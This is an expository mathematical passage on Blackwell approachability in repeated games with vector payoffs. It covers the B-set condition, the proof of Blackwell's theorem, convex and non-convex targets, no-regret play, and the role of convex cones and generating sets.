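# Blackwell approachability with mixed actions: the B-set condition, convex cones and no-regret play

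## Repeated games with vector payoffs

Blackwell approachability is a theory of repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector, or list of numbers. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, David Blackwell (1956) asked what a player can guarantee in such a game against an opponent who may be hostile. When the payoff is a single number, the player can aim for a lower or upper bound. Vectors have no obvious order from worse to better, so the player instead chooses a target set and tries to bring the long-run average payoff to it. Game theorists have used the theory to build strategies for games with incomplete information, and machine learning researchers use it to design algorithms that make decisions or predictions without a statistical model of what comes next.

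Suppose a forecaster issues an interval each day that should contain the next day's value. She wants the interval to be short and to miss on at most a fraction α of days. Each day's payoff is then a vector whose first entry is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and whose second entry is the interval's length. Her target for the average payoff is a rectangle, with a miss rate between 0 and α and an average length below some bound. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) treats the problem in this form.

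### The protocol

Write a for the player's action, b for the opponent's, and r(a,b) for the payoff, a vector of d numbers. In round t,

- the player chooses a_t;
- the opponent chooses b_t;
- the player observes the payoff r_t = r(a_t, b_t).

After T rounds the average payoff is r̄_T = (r_1 + … + r_T)/T. The player knows the function r and the target set C in advance, and payoffs stay within a fixed bound. A strategy is a rule that picks the next action based on what the player has observed so far.

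The theory assumes nothing about how the opponent chooses. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, calls the opponent Nature and assigns it no payoff, aims or rationality. Nature may represent the weather, a malicious rival or a crowd of unrelated people, and its past moves need not predict its future ones. Kwon (2020), in *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs*, goes further and lets the opponent's action b_t depend on everything before it, including the player's action a_t in the same round.

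Often the player has only a finite list of pure actions, numbered 1 to n. A mixed action is a probability distribution over that list. If a puts probability a(i) on pure action i, the expected payoff is

r(a,b) = a(1) r(1,b) + … + a(n) r(n,b),

which is linear in a. The opponent may mix too, and the payoff then averages over b in the same way. For now r(a,b) counts as the payoff the player receives; the gap between it and the payoff of an action actually drawn gets a section of its own.

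Mixing already helps the forecaster. Suppose the widest interval available has length 2L and always contains the true value. If she issues it with probability 1 − α and an interval of length zero with probability α, her expected error rate is at most α and her expected length is (1 − α)2L, whatever the opponent does. These intervals are worthless as forecasts, but no strategy can guarantee a shorter average length at the same error rate against every opponent, because an opponent can keep placing the true value where only the widest interval contains it.

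### One number per round

For d = 1 the question has had a complete answer since John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let the payoff be a single number that the player wants to keep low, such as a loss. If a and b range over mixed actions, then

min_a max_b r(a,b) = max_b min_a r(a,b).

On the left, the player commits first and the opponent replies; on the right, the order is reversed. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and their common value v is the value of the game. Maurice Sion extended the result beyond finite sets of actions in 1958. For the games here, it is enough that both action sets are compact and convex and the payoff is linear in each action separately.

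In a simple game, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player loses 1 if the sides match and 0 otherwise. If she knew the opponent's probabilities, she could show the side the opponent shows less often and lose at most 1/2 on average. She can guarantee the same bound without knowing them by showing each side with probability 1/2, which loses exactly 1/2 on average against any opponent. Rigollet and Forrow (2015) conclude more generally in *Mathematics of Machine Learning* that if a player has a good reply to each opposing mixed action, she has one mixed action that is good against them all.

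The player can force a set if a single action puts the payoff in it against every b. The response condition is weaker. It requires only that for every mixed action b of the opponent, the player has some mixed action a, which may depend on b, with r(a,b) in the set. For a half-line (−∞, c], both conditions hold exactly when c is at least v, as *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) notes. Repetition does not help the player in one dimension either. If c is below v, the opponent has a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff at v or above, and playing it in every round keeps the average there too. MIT's *Approachability in Two-Player Games* gives the full argument for a player who prefers high payoffs.

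### Two numbers per round

The equivalence fails in two dimensions. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) introduces the subject with the standard counterexample. One player picks a number a between 0 and 1, the other picks a number b in the same range, and the payoff is the pair (a,b). The target is the diagonal of the unit square, the set of pairs (z,z).

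The response condition holds because the player can answer any b with a = b. But no single a works against every b. The point (a, b) lies at distance |a − b|/√2 from the diagonal, and for any a, either b = 0 or b = 1 is at least 1/2 away from a. So in one round the opponent can always keep the payoff at least 0.35 from the target. Letting a be the probability of one of two pure actions does not help, since a mixed action is still a number between 0 and 1. Playing the same a forever does not help either, because the opponent can repeat her reply.

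What does work is copying. The player starts with a_1 = 0 and from then on repeats the opponent's last move, a_t = b_{t−1}. Over T rounds the first coordinates add up to b_1 + … + b_{T−1} and the second to b_1 + … + b_T. The two sums differ only by b_T, which is at most 1, so

distance from r̄_T to the diagonal = b_T/(T√2) ≤ 1/(T√2).

This calculation holds however the opponent chooses her moves. Suppose she plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The player then plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and every payoff is (0,1) or (1,0), the two corners of the square farthest from the diagonal. But after any even number of rounds, the average payoff is (1/2, 1/2), which is on the diagonal.

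Rigollet and Forrow write the limit of the average as a point (z̄, z̄), which is slightly too strong because the average need not converge. An opponent who alternates between stretches of 0s and 1s, each much longer than the last, can keep the average moving up and down the diagonal. The distance to the diagonal still goes to zero, which is all the player wanted.

### What "approachable" means

The distance from a point y to a closed set C is the length of the shortest segment from y to C:

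d(y, C) = min over z in C of ‖y − z‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The set C is approachable if the player has a strategy such that, for every ε > 0, there is a round T₀ after which d(r̄_T, C) stays below ε against every opponent.

The order of the quantifiers means that the player must be able to name T₀ before knowing whom she faces. In the diagonal game she can, since the bound above gives 71 rounds for ε = 0.01. Abernethy and colleagues, and more recently *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026), use a looser definition, which requires only that the distance tend to zero along each sequence of opposing moves. On its own, that would admit a strategy whose distance after T rounds is K/T, where K depends on the opponent and can be arbitrarily large, so that no single T₀ works against every opponent. For closed convex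 targets, the looser definition admits no additional sets, because Blackwell's strategy converges at a rate that holds against every opponent.

If the player draws pure actions at random, the average payoff is also random, so the definition has to allow a small probability of failure. Perchet requires that, for T₀ large enough, the probability that the distance ever reaches ε after round T₀ be at most ε, whatever the opponent's strategy.

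### The geometry, in the plane

Approachability proofs use a few ideas from convex geometry. The running example is the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. In the plane, this is the lower-left quadrant, including its two edges.

The inner product of y and x is ⟨y, x⟩ = y_1x_1 + … + y_dx_d. For nonzero vectors, it is positive if the angle between them is acute, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if the angle is obtuse. For a nonzero vector x and a number c, the points y with ⟨y, x⟩ = c form a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a line perpendicular to x. The points with ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ c form a half-space, which consists of the hyperplane and everything on the side opposite to the direction of x.

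Half-spaces matter because they reduce the vector problem to a scalar one. Whether r(a,b) lies in a half-space depends only on the number ⟨r(a,b), x⟩, so the minimax theorem applies. In the diagonal game, take x = (1, −1) and c = 0. The half-space is then the region on and above the diagonal, and the player forces it with a = 0. She forces the region on and below the diagonal, given by x = (−1, 1), with a = 1. The diagonal is the intersection of the two regions. She can force either region but not both at once, because they require different actions. Blackwell's B-set condition, the subject of the next section, is a requirement on half-spaces of this kind.

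The projection of y onto C is the point of C nearest to y. A closed convex set has exactly one such point for each y, but a set that is not convex may have several. For example, every point on a circle is equally close to its centre. Projecting onto the negative orthant replaces every positive coordinate with zero. The point (3, −2) goes to (0, −2), at distance 3, and the point (3, 4) goes to the origin, at distance 5.

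A closed convex cone is a nonempty closed set that contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. In the plane, these cones are the origin alone, a ray from the origin, a wedge with its tip at the origin, a line through the origin, a half-plane bounded by such a line, and the whole plane. The negative orthant is a wedge with a right angle at its tip. The diagonal of the unit square is not a cone because it stops at (1,1). Extending it to a full line changes nothing in the game, because the point on the line nearest to any payoff in the square already lies on the diagonal.

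The polar cone C° of a cone C is the set of directions x with ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ 0 for all y in C, which are the directions at an angle of at least 90 degrees to everything in C. In the plane, the opening angles of a wedge and its polar add up to 180 degrees, so a narrower wedge has a wider polar. The polar of a line is the perpendicular line. The polar of the negative orthant is the positive orthant, the set of vectors with no negative coordinate. This is because any x in the polar must have a non-positive inner product with (−1, 0) and with (0, −1), which makes both of its coordinates non-negative. Conversely, a vector with no negative coordinate has a non-positive inner product with any vector that has no positive coordinate.

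If y lies outside a closed convex cone C, the vector from the projection of y onto C to y belongs to the polar cone C°. Kwon recalls from work by Jean-Jacques Moreau that this vector is the projection of y onto C°. When C is the negative orthant, the two projections are the negative and positive parts of y. For example, (3, −2) = (0, −2) + (3, 0), where (0, −2) is the nearest point of the target and (3, 0) is the direction in which the average payoff has strayed from it.

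The last notion is the support function. For a compact set X, it assigns to each y the number

σ_X(y) = max over x in X of ⟨y, x⟩.

With a suitable X inside C°, σ_X(y) measures how far y is from C. Suppose C is the negative orthant. If X consists of the vectors in the positive orthant of length at most 1, then σ_X(y) is the Euclidean distance from y to C, a case of a formula that Abernethy and colleagues state for every closed convex cone. If X is instead the set of probability vectors, then σ_X(y) is the largest coordinate of y. Both values are positive exactly when y is outside C. At (3, 4), the first choice of X gives 5 and the second gives 4. At (−1, −2), which is inside C, they give 0 and −1.

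### Regret as a vector

In many decision problems the player wants to earn a lot, but she cannot guarantee any interesting amount against an arbitrary opponent. Perchet points out that the opponent may pay zero in every round whatever she does. In the 1950s James Hannan proposed a relative standard, now called regret. Suppose the player has d pure actions and the opponent's move b is a list of payoffs, b(j) for action j, where higher payoffs are now better. A mixed action a earns ⟨b, a⟩. The regret against alternative j in that round is b(j) − ⟨b, a⟩, the amount j would have earned minus the amount the player earned. A strategy has no regret if, whatever the opponent does, the limit superior of her average regret against each j is at most zero.

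Since the no-regret condition must hold for each j, it can be written as a condition on a vector. If the payoff r(a,b) is the vector of the d regrets in a round, having no regret means that the average payoff approaches the negative orthant. The vector needs no extra coordinates for mixed alternatives, because the regret against a mixed alternative is a weighted average of the regrets against pure ones.

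A scalar game whose payoff is the largest regret in each round would track the wrong quantity, because the average of the largest regrets can overstate the largest average regret. Suppose the player mixes two actions half and half, and the opponent's choices give those actions payoffs of (1, 0) in one round and (0, 1) in the next. The regret vectors are (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). The largest coordinate is 1/2 in both rounds, but the average vector is (0, 0), so the player has no average regret. Summing the coordinates can instead understate regret. If the payoffs were (1, 0) in both rounds, the average vector would be (1/2, −1/2), whose coordinates sum to zero even though the player's regret against the first action is 1/2. The distance from the average vector to the negative orthant avoids both errors. It is never smaller than the largest average regret, so any rate at which the player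 drives the distance to zero also bounds her average regret against every alternative.

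## The B-set condition and Blackwell's theorem

In the diagonal game, the player can force the half-space on either side of the diagonal, but no single action forces both. Over many rounds she does not need one, because she can check the average payoff after each round and, in the next, force a half-space that does not contain it. Blackwell turned this idea into a condition on arbitrary closed sets and proved that any set meeting it is approachable.

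### The condition

A closed set C is a B-set if, for every point z, there are a nearest point p of C and a mixed action a such that

⟨r(a,b) − p, z − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every b.

If z is in C, then p = z and any action will do. If z is outside C, the hyperplane through p perpendicular to the segment from p to z divides the space in two. The player needs an action whose expected payoff is on the hyperplane or on the side opposite z, whatever the opponent does. The expected payoff need not be in C or even near it.

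In one dimension, let C be the half-line (−∞, c] and take z > c. The nearest point of C to z is c, and z − c is positive, so the inequality becomes r(a,b) ≤ c. The half-line is therefore a B-set exactly when the player has a mixed action a that satisfies this inequality for every b.

In the diagonal game, take z = (0.8, 0.2). The nearest point of the diagonal is p = (0.5, 0.5), so z − p = (0.3, −0.3) and the inner product is 0.3(a − b). This is non-positive for every b only if a = 0. For points above the diagonal the sign flips, and the player needs a = 1. The diagonal is therefore a B-set, since she has a suitable action in each case, even though she cannot force the payoff onto the diagonal in one round.

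Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues (2018), in *Approachability with Constraints*, test the condition only at points z in the convex hull of the possible payoffs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This is enough for playing the game because the average payoff never leaves the hull. When C is a convex cone, the point p drops out of the inequality, which makes the condition easier to check. The next section covers this case.

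### Blackwell's strategy

The definition already contains a strategy. In round 1 the player does anything. After T rounds,

- she computes the average payoff r̄_T;
- if r̄_T is in C, she plays any action;
- otherwise she takes z = r̄_T, finds a nearest point p_T for which the condition holds, and plays the corresponding mixed action.

A convex target has only one nearest point. The player then finds the action by solving a scalar game in which they try to keep ⟨r(a,b), r̄_T − p_T⟩ low. Perchet points out that this is a linear program if both players have finitely many pure actions.

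In the diagonal game, the strategy is to play 0 when the player's total so far exceeds the opponent's, and 1 when it falls short. The difference between the totals then never exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the player's total is ahead by at most 1, the player adds 0 and the opponent adds at most 1, so the difference drops by at most 1. If the player's total is behind by at most 1, the difference rises by at most 1. If the totals are equal, one round changes the difference by at most 1. The distance to the diagonal after T rounds is therefore at most 1/(T√2), the same bound as for copying the opponent's last move.

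To play this way, it is enough for the player to learn the average payoff after each round, as Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin (2009) note in *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games*. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, based on a 1959 thesis that Blackwell supervised, studies a player who learns nothing about the opponent's moves. She can approach a closed set only if it contains all the expected payoffs of a single mixed action, so she cannot approach the diagonal, and repetition lets her force only what she could already force in expectation in one round. Katz also showed that the B-set condition is again sufficient if she sees the opponent's moves but forgets her own.

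### Proof of the theorem

Blackwell's theorem is that every B-set is approachable, and that this strategy approaches it. The proof tracks how δ_T, the distance from r̄_T to C, changes from one round to the next.

The nearest point to the new average is unknown, but p_T still belongs to C, so the new distance cannot exceed the distance to p_T:

δ_{T+1} ≤ ‖r̄_{T+1} − p_T‖.

The new average is a weighted mean of the old average and the new payoff. Subtracting p_T and multiplying by T + 1 gives

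(T+1)(r̄_{T+1} − p_T) = T(r̄_T − p_T) + (r_{T+1} − p_T).

Now take squared lengths on both sides. Since ‖r̄_T − p_T‖ = δ_T,

(T+1)²δ_{T+1}² ≤ T²δ_T² + 2T⟨r_{T+1} − p_T, r̄_T − p_T⟩ + ‖r_{T+1} − p_T‖².

The middle term is where the B-set condition comes in. With z = r̄_T and p = p_T, the player chose her action so that this inner product is at most zero for every b, including the b that the opponent went on to play. If r̄_T was already in C, then r̄_T − p_T is zero and so is the middle term. In both cases it can go, and what remains is

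(T+1)²δ_{T+1}² ≤ T²δ_T² + D²,

where D is a bound on the distance between a payoff and a point of C at which the player aims. The first round contributes at most D² too, because δ_1 is no larger than the distance from r_1 to any point of C. After T rounds, then, T²δ_T² is at most TD², and

δ_T ≤ D/√T.

This is an inequality version of Pythagoras's theorem. Each round adds a vector of length at most D to the accumulated displacement T(r̄_T − p_T), at an angle of at least 90 degrees to it, so the squared length grows by at most D² per round. Without the angle restriction, the opponent could make the lengths add up and keep the average at a distance D. The proof does not depend on how the opponent plays, so the player can name the round T₀ in advance, as the definition of approachability requires.

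The proof doesn't use the convexity of C or the minimax theorem. If the player draws a pure action from a, the middle term is at most zero only on average.

### How good the constant and the rate are

If C is unbounded, it may not be obvious that a suitable D exists. A slightly different expansion settles this and gives a cleaner constant. Write the new average as the old one plus a small step:

r̄_{T+1} − p_T = (r̄_T − p_T) + (r_{T+1} − r̄_T)/(T+1).

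By the B-set condition, the inner product of r_{T+1} − r̄_T with r̄_T − p_T is at most −δ_T². So the step points back towards the target, and squaring gives

δ_{T+1}² ≤ (1 − 2/(T+1))δ_T² + ρ²/(T+1)²,

where ρ is the largest distance between two possible payoffs. Katz proved convergence from a recursion of this form. Multiplying through by (T+1)² and adding up gives δ_T ≤ ρ/√T from the second round on, for any B-set, bounded or not.

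If no payoff is longer than R, then ρ is at most 2R, which recovers the bound 2R/√T that Perchet attributes to Blackwell. The first expansion can give a smaller bound for particular targets. When C contains only the origin, the player always aims at the origin, so D is R and the bound is R/√T.

In the diagonal game ρ is √2, and the theorem guarantees a distance below 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. The direct calculation gave 71 rounds. The theorem's bound is so much looser because it also applies to games in which no strategy does better than order 1/√T.

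In the regret game with two actions, no strategy can improve on the 1/√T rate by more than a constant factor. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin each round, and action 1 earns 1 on heads while action 2 earns 1 on tails. The player's expected total over T rounds is T/2 whatever she does. The better action in hindsight earns the larger of the number of heads and the number of tails, which for large T exceeds T/2 by about 0.4√T on average. Her expected average regret is therefore at least about 0.4/√T, and some sequence of tosses gives her at least that much. The distance from the average regret vector to the negative orthant is at least as large as the average regret, so the same lower bound applies to it. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* is right to call the rate optimal in this sense, though that rate is not optimal for every game.

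This limitation arises partly because the player commits before she sees the opponent's move. In a continuous-time version analysed by As Soulaimani and colleagues, she can react to the opponent's current move and bring the distance down to 2R/t by time t.

She can afford to be a little careless. Suppose she solves each round's scalar game only approximately, so that the inner product may be as large as some ε > 0. The same addition then gives

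δ_T² ≤ D²/T + ε,

and the distance eventually falls to about √ε. Perchet proves a more general version in which the error changes from round to round; if the errors tend to zero, so does the distance in expectation.

In early rounds, the bound allows the average to be far from C. This matters to a player who must never break some constraint, such as a student who loses her fellowship if her average grade drops too low. Fournier and colleagues asked when a player can approach a target while keeping her average payoff inside an open convex set K in every round. This is possible exactly when the part of the target in the closure of K is approachable and she has a safe action, one whose payoff lies in K whatever the opponent does. In their strategy, she plays the safe action whenever the average comes close to the boundary of K and otherwise plays to approach the target. She uses the safe action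 so rarely that the convergence rate remains of order 1/√T.

### Convex targets

Suppose now that C is closed and convex, both sides choose from compact convex sets of actions, and the payoff is linear in each action. Then the following statements are equivalent:

- C is approachable;
- C is a B-set;
- the player can force every half-space that contains C;
- C satisfies the response condition: for every b there is an a with r(a,b) in C.

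The proof goes round in a circle, starting from the response condition. Take a half-space that contains C, consisting of the points y with ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ c. For every b, the player has a reply that puts the payoff in C and hence in the half-space. So

max_b min_a ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ ≤ c.

The minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum, so min_a max_b ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ is also at most c. An action that attains this minimum forces the half-space for this direction x, but a different half-space may need a different action.

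Next, suppose that the player can force every half-space containing C, and let z be a point outside C with nearest point p in C. The half-space of points y with ⟨y − p, z − p⟩ ≤ 0 contains C. If some y in C lay outside it, the segment from p to y would make an acute angle with z − p, so a point a short way along the segment would be closer to z than p is. That point would be in C by convexity, contradicting the choice of p. The player can therefore force this half-space, and an action that does so satisfies the B-set condition at z.

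Blackwell's theorem shows that B-sets are approachable. It remains to show that if C is approachable, it satisfies the response condition. Suppose the condition fails at some b₀, so that no action a puts r(a,b₀) in C. The payoffs r(a,b₀) form a compact set at some positive distance δ from C. If the opponent plays b₀ in every round, the average payoff is r(ā,b₀), where ā is the average of the player's actions. This payoff is also in the compact set, so its distance from C is always at least δ, and C is not approachable. By the law of large numbers, the same holds in the long run if the opponent has to draw pure actions from b₀.

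A target is excludable if the opponent can keep the average payoff a fixed distance away from it in the long run. The last step also shows that the opponent can do this by repeating b₀, so a closed convex set is either approachable by the player or excludable by the opponent.

Abernethy and colleagues prove the link between the half-space and response conditions without using the repeated game. If the response condition fails at b₀, the payoffs r(a,b₀) form a convex set disjoint from C, and a hyperplane separates the two. The player cannot force the half-space on C's side, which contains C, because against b₀ every action gives a payoff outside it. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) states the half-space condition using the support function σ_C of C. For each direction x, the player needs an action a with ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ ≤ σ_C(x) for every b, where σ_C(x) is the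 smallest c for which the half-space {z : ⟨z, x⟩ ≤ c} contains C.

The response condition is often the quickest to check by hand. In the forecaster's game, suppose the rectangle's bound on average length is below (1 − α)2L. When only the widest interval ever contains the true value, no reply of hers lands in the rectangle, so it is not approachable, even if she adapts to past data. If the bound is at least (1 − α)2L, the rectangle is approachable, because her mixture of widest and zero-length intervals lands in it against every b. A practical advantage of Blackwell's strategy over this mixture is that she may issue any intervals, including short ones, while her average is inside the rectangle.

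The player cannot simply play a response to b, since she does not know b when she chooses. In *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, Bernstein and Shimkin (2013) built an approachability strategy that computes a response in each round and never projects onto the target. It keeps the expected average payoff less than ρ/√T from the target. They designed it for problems such as regret with side constraints, where the target has a complicated shape but a good reply to a known b is easy to find.

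Perchet cites a proof by Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis that deciding whether a convex target is approachable is NP-hard, even when the target is the origin alone. So a player may have no practical way to find out beforehand whether Blackwell's strategy will work, even if each round is easy to carry out.

She loses little by trying it anyway. Let

δ* = max_b min_a d(r(a,b), C)

be the distance at which the opponent can hold her by repeating his best b. If she widens C by δ* in every direction, the wider set satisfies the response condition and is approachable. For a point outside the wider set, the direction from the nearest point is the same as it was for C. An action that minimises the largest inner product in that direction therefore suits both sets. As Perchet shows, a player who runs Blackwell's strategy on C with such actions ends up within δ* of it, up to a term of order 1/√T. No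 strategy can guarantee a smaller distance in the limit, and she never has to compute δ*.

All of this assumes that the player observes her payoffs. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, constructed a game in which she receives only a random signal about each round. In this game, she can approach every half-space containing a certain convex set but not the set itself.

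### Targets that are not convex

For other closed sets, the B-set condition is still sufficient, since the proof of Blackwell's theorem did not use convexity. It is no longer necessary, because a strategy that approaches a set also approaches any larger set, and a set that contains a B-set may not be a B-set itself.

A game with scalar payoffs is enough to show this. The player has two pure actions, where action 0 pays 0 and action 1 pays the number b in {0,1} that the opponent picks. If the player chooses action 1 with probability a, the expected payoff is ab. The target set is {0,1}.

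At z = 0.9 the nearest point of the target is 1. The condition asks for an action with

(ab − 1)(0.9 − 1) ≤ 0 for every b,

which means ab ≥ 1. No action achieves that against b = 0, so {0,1} is not a B-set. Yet the player can approach it by playing action 0 for ever, which keeps the average at exactly 0. The smaller set {0} is a B-set: for z > 0 the condition is abz ≤ 0, and a = 0 satisfies it. For z < 0 every action does.

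A player who always aims for the nearest point of the larger target can fail. Suppose she starts with action 1 and the opponent repeats the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0. The average never drops below 0.75, so the nearest point of the target is always 1. If she keeps playing action 1, the only action that can raise the average, it settles at 0.75, which is 0.25 away from the target. To avoid this, she has to know not to aim for the point 1. Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, gives a similar example in the plane and remarks that it is unclear how to approach such a set without first finding the B-set inside it.

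Hou (1971) and Spinat (2002), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for approachability*, proved that a closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a nonempty B-set. Blackwell's theorem gives the "if" direction. The idea for the converse is to remove from an approachable set the points that are of no use to the player.

Suppose that C is compact and approachable, and that the condition fails at some z with nearest point p. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a mixed action b₀ that puts the expected payoff strictly on z's side of the hyperplane through p, whatever the player does. The ball around z with p on its surface has no point of C in its interior. If the average payoff comes very close to p late in the game, the opponent can play b₀ for long enough to move the average into the ball, to a fixed positive distance from C. A strategy that approaches C must therefore keep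 the average payoff away from p in the long run, so the player can approach C even with a small open ball around p removed.

In the two-point example, p is 1 and b₀ is 0. If the average is close to 1 after n rounds, then n more rounds of b = 0 bring it to about 1/2, which is as far from the target as it can get. So we remove the point 1, leaving {0}.

There are two ways to finish the argument. Perchet, following Spinat, starts with a smallest approachable subset of C. No more points can be removed from it, so it must be a B-set. Telgarsky removes points from C in stages. Either nothing is left after finitely many stages, in which case C was not approachable, or the remaining sets shrink to a nonempty B-set. The stages also yield an explicit strategy for the opponent when C is not approachable. Telgarsky found that Spinat's proof of one lemma, about limits of approachable sets, appears to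 be incomplete, and proved a stronger version by other means, so the theorem still holds.

The B-set inside C need not be convex. Spinat gave an example of a non-convex approachable set with no smaller approachable subset, so an approachable set need not contain a convex approachable subset. The response condition is necessary for approaching any closed target, because the argument with an opponent who repeats b₀ works for a target of any shape. Without convexity the condition is not sufficient, as a later section shows, but Bernstein and Shimkin note that it still guarantees that the player can approach the convex hull of the target.

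Hou also studied games with random payoffs and showed that, under certain conditions on the payoffs' moments, only the mean payoffs determine which sets are approachable. Sackrowitz (1972), in *A Note on Approachability in a Two-person Game*, proved that this result holds whenever the means exist.

One can also state the B-set condition at the points of C, using proximal normals. A vector v is a proximal normal to C at a point p of C if p is a nearest point of C to p + v. The set C is a B-set exactly when, for each such p and v, the player has a mixed action a with ⟨r(a,b) − p, v⟩ ≤ 0 for every b. Using this form, As Soulaimani and colleagues showed that B-sets are exactly the sets in which a player can keep the state of a related continuous-time game. Numerical methods exist for computing the largest such set inside a given set, so they can be used to test whether a target contains a B-set.

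A set that is not convex may be neither approachable nor excludable, and Blackwell gave an example. He conjectured that every set is either approachable by the player or excludable by the opponent in a weaker sense, which lets each side choose its strategy based on a known number of rounds. Vieille proved this in *Weak Approachability*.

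## Convex cones and why a generating set is enough

If the target is a closed convex cone, the B-set inequality at a point z depends only on the vector z − p, where p is the point of the cone nearest to z. Scaling that vector by a positive number doesn't change whether the inequality holds, so the player only has to check one vector on each ray of the polar cone.

### The condition for a cone

Let C be a closed convex cone, z any point, p the nearest point of C to z, and x = z − p. Because p is the nearest point, x belongs to the polar cone C° and is perpendicular to p (Moreau's decomposition theorem).

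To see that p and x are perpendicular, compare p with its own multiples. Every λp with λ ≥ 0 is in C, so

‖z − λp‖² = ‖z‖² − 2λ⟨z, p⟩ + λ²‖p‖²

is smallest at λ = 1. Setting the derivative at λ = 1 to zero gives ⟨z, p⟩ = ‖p‖², which is the same as ⟨p, x⟩ = 0. (If p is the origin, this is trivial.)

To show that x is in C°, let y be any point in C and let t > 0. The point p + ty is also in C and is no closer to z than p is, so ‖x − ty‖² ≥ ‖x‖². Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖x‖² and dividing by t gives −2⟨y, x⟩ + t‖y‖² ≥ 0. Letting t go to zero gives ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ 0.

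The left side of the B-set inequality is now

⟨r(a,b) − p, x⟩ = ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ − ⟨p, x⟩ = ⟨r(a,b), x⟩.

It remains to find out which directions x can occur. They all lie in C°, and Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto (2023), in *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games*, point out that they fill it. Given any x in C°, start from the point z = x. For every y in C,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² − 2⟨y, x⟩ + ‖y‖² ≥ ‖x‖²,

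so the nearest point of C to x is the origin, and z − p is x itself. A closed convex cone C is therefore a B-set exactly when

for every x in C° there is an action a(x) with ⟨r(a(x),b), x⟩ ≤ 0 for every b.

Kwon takes this as the definition of a B-set for cones and calls the rule that assigns a(x) to x an oracle.

In the diagonal game, extending the diagonal to a full line makes the target a cone. This is why p cancelled out of the inner product 0.3(a − b) in the earlier calculation.

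Every hyperplane in the condition now passes through the origin. The version with proximal normals leads to the same conclusion. A formula that Perchet gives for convex sets implies that the normals to C at a point y in C are the directions in C° perpendicular to y. At the origin, every direction in C° is a normal, so checking the condition there covers every other point of C.

Directions outside C° need no check, because no half-space whose outward normal lies outside C° contains C. The support function σ_C(x) of C is 0 if x is in C° and infinite otherwise.

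The choice of inner product doesn't matter either. Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto use the response condition to show that changing it from round to round never affects whether a cone passes. Their argument assumes payoffs are linear in each action, up to constants. For weighted coordinates, a direct argument avoids this assumption. Suppose the player replaces ⟨y, x⟩ with w_1y_1x_1 + … + w_dy_dx_d for some positive weights. A direction x is in the new polar cone exactly when (w_1x_1, …, w_dx_d) is in the old one, and the new inequality at x is the old inequality at that vector, so the player has the same set of inequalities to satisfy.

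A target that is not a cone can often be turned into one. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) describes a construction by Abernethy and colleagues for a bounded closed convex target S. Let κ be the length of the longest vector in S, assumed positive. The construction gives every payoff an extra coordinate equal to κ, and the new target is the cone of all non-negative multiples of the vectors (κ, s) with s in S. The distance from a payoff to S is at most twice the distance from the extended payoff to this cone.

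The cone condition in the extended game is equivalent to the half-space condition for S. A direction (x_0, x) is in the polar of the new cone when κx_0 + σ_S(x) ≤ 0, and the player then needs an action a with κx_0 + ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ ≤ 0 for every b. The hardest case is κx_0 = −σ_S(x), where the requirement becomes ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ ≤ σ_S(x) for every b.

### One direction on each ray

Suppose X is a subset of C° such that every nonzero x in C° is a positive multiple of some member of X. The generating-set lemma shows that C is a B-set if the player has a suitable action for every member of X.

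For the proof, take a nonzero x in C° and write it as λx′ with x′ in X and λ > 0. If a is the action for x′, then

⟨r(a,b), x⟩ = λ⟨r(a,b), x′⟩ ≤ 0 for every b,

so a also works for x. If x = 0, any action works.

The proof does not use the minimax theorem or assume anything about how payoffs depend on actions, so it applies equally to a player who mixes and to one who must choose from an arbitrary set of pure actions. It also shows that an oracle can return the same action along each ray. A player who follows Blackwell's strategy therefore does not have to divide the total payoff by the number of rounds, T. If p is the nearest point of C to the average payoff, then Tp is the nearest point to the total payoff, and the vectors from these points to the corresponding payoffs differ only in length. Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto define the strategy using the total.

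For a general convex target C, scaling x by λ > 0 multiplies both sides of ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ ≤ σ_C(x) by λ. This is why *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* can state Blackwell's theorem with directions from a ball instead of the whole space.

It will help later if X is also convex and compact. Kwon calls a convex compact set X a generator of a closed convex cone if its non-negative multiples fill that cone. Each vector in the cone must be a multiple of a single member of X, without taking sums. In this report the cone is usually C°.

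The simplest example is the simplex, the set of probability vectors, which generates the positive orthant. Dividing any nonzero vector in the orthant by the sum of its coordinates gives a probability vector on the same ray. So when the target is the negative orthant in the plane, the player needs to check only the directions (s, 1 − s) for s between 0 and 1.

Every closed convex cone has a generator, such as its intersection with the unit ball of a norm. This intersection is convex and compact, and it contains every nonzero vector of the cone divided by its norm. Another norm gives another generator, which can be useful when the player cares about a particular measure of distance.

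A third kind of generator is the convex hull of finitely many nonzero points, provided the hull does not contain the origin. The hull is compact, and its multiples form a closed cone, as a lemma below shows. Kwon uses such a generator for choosing subsets of items.

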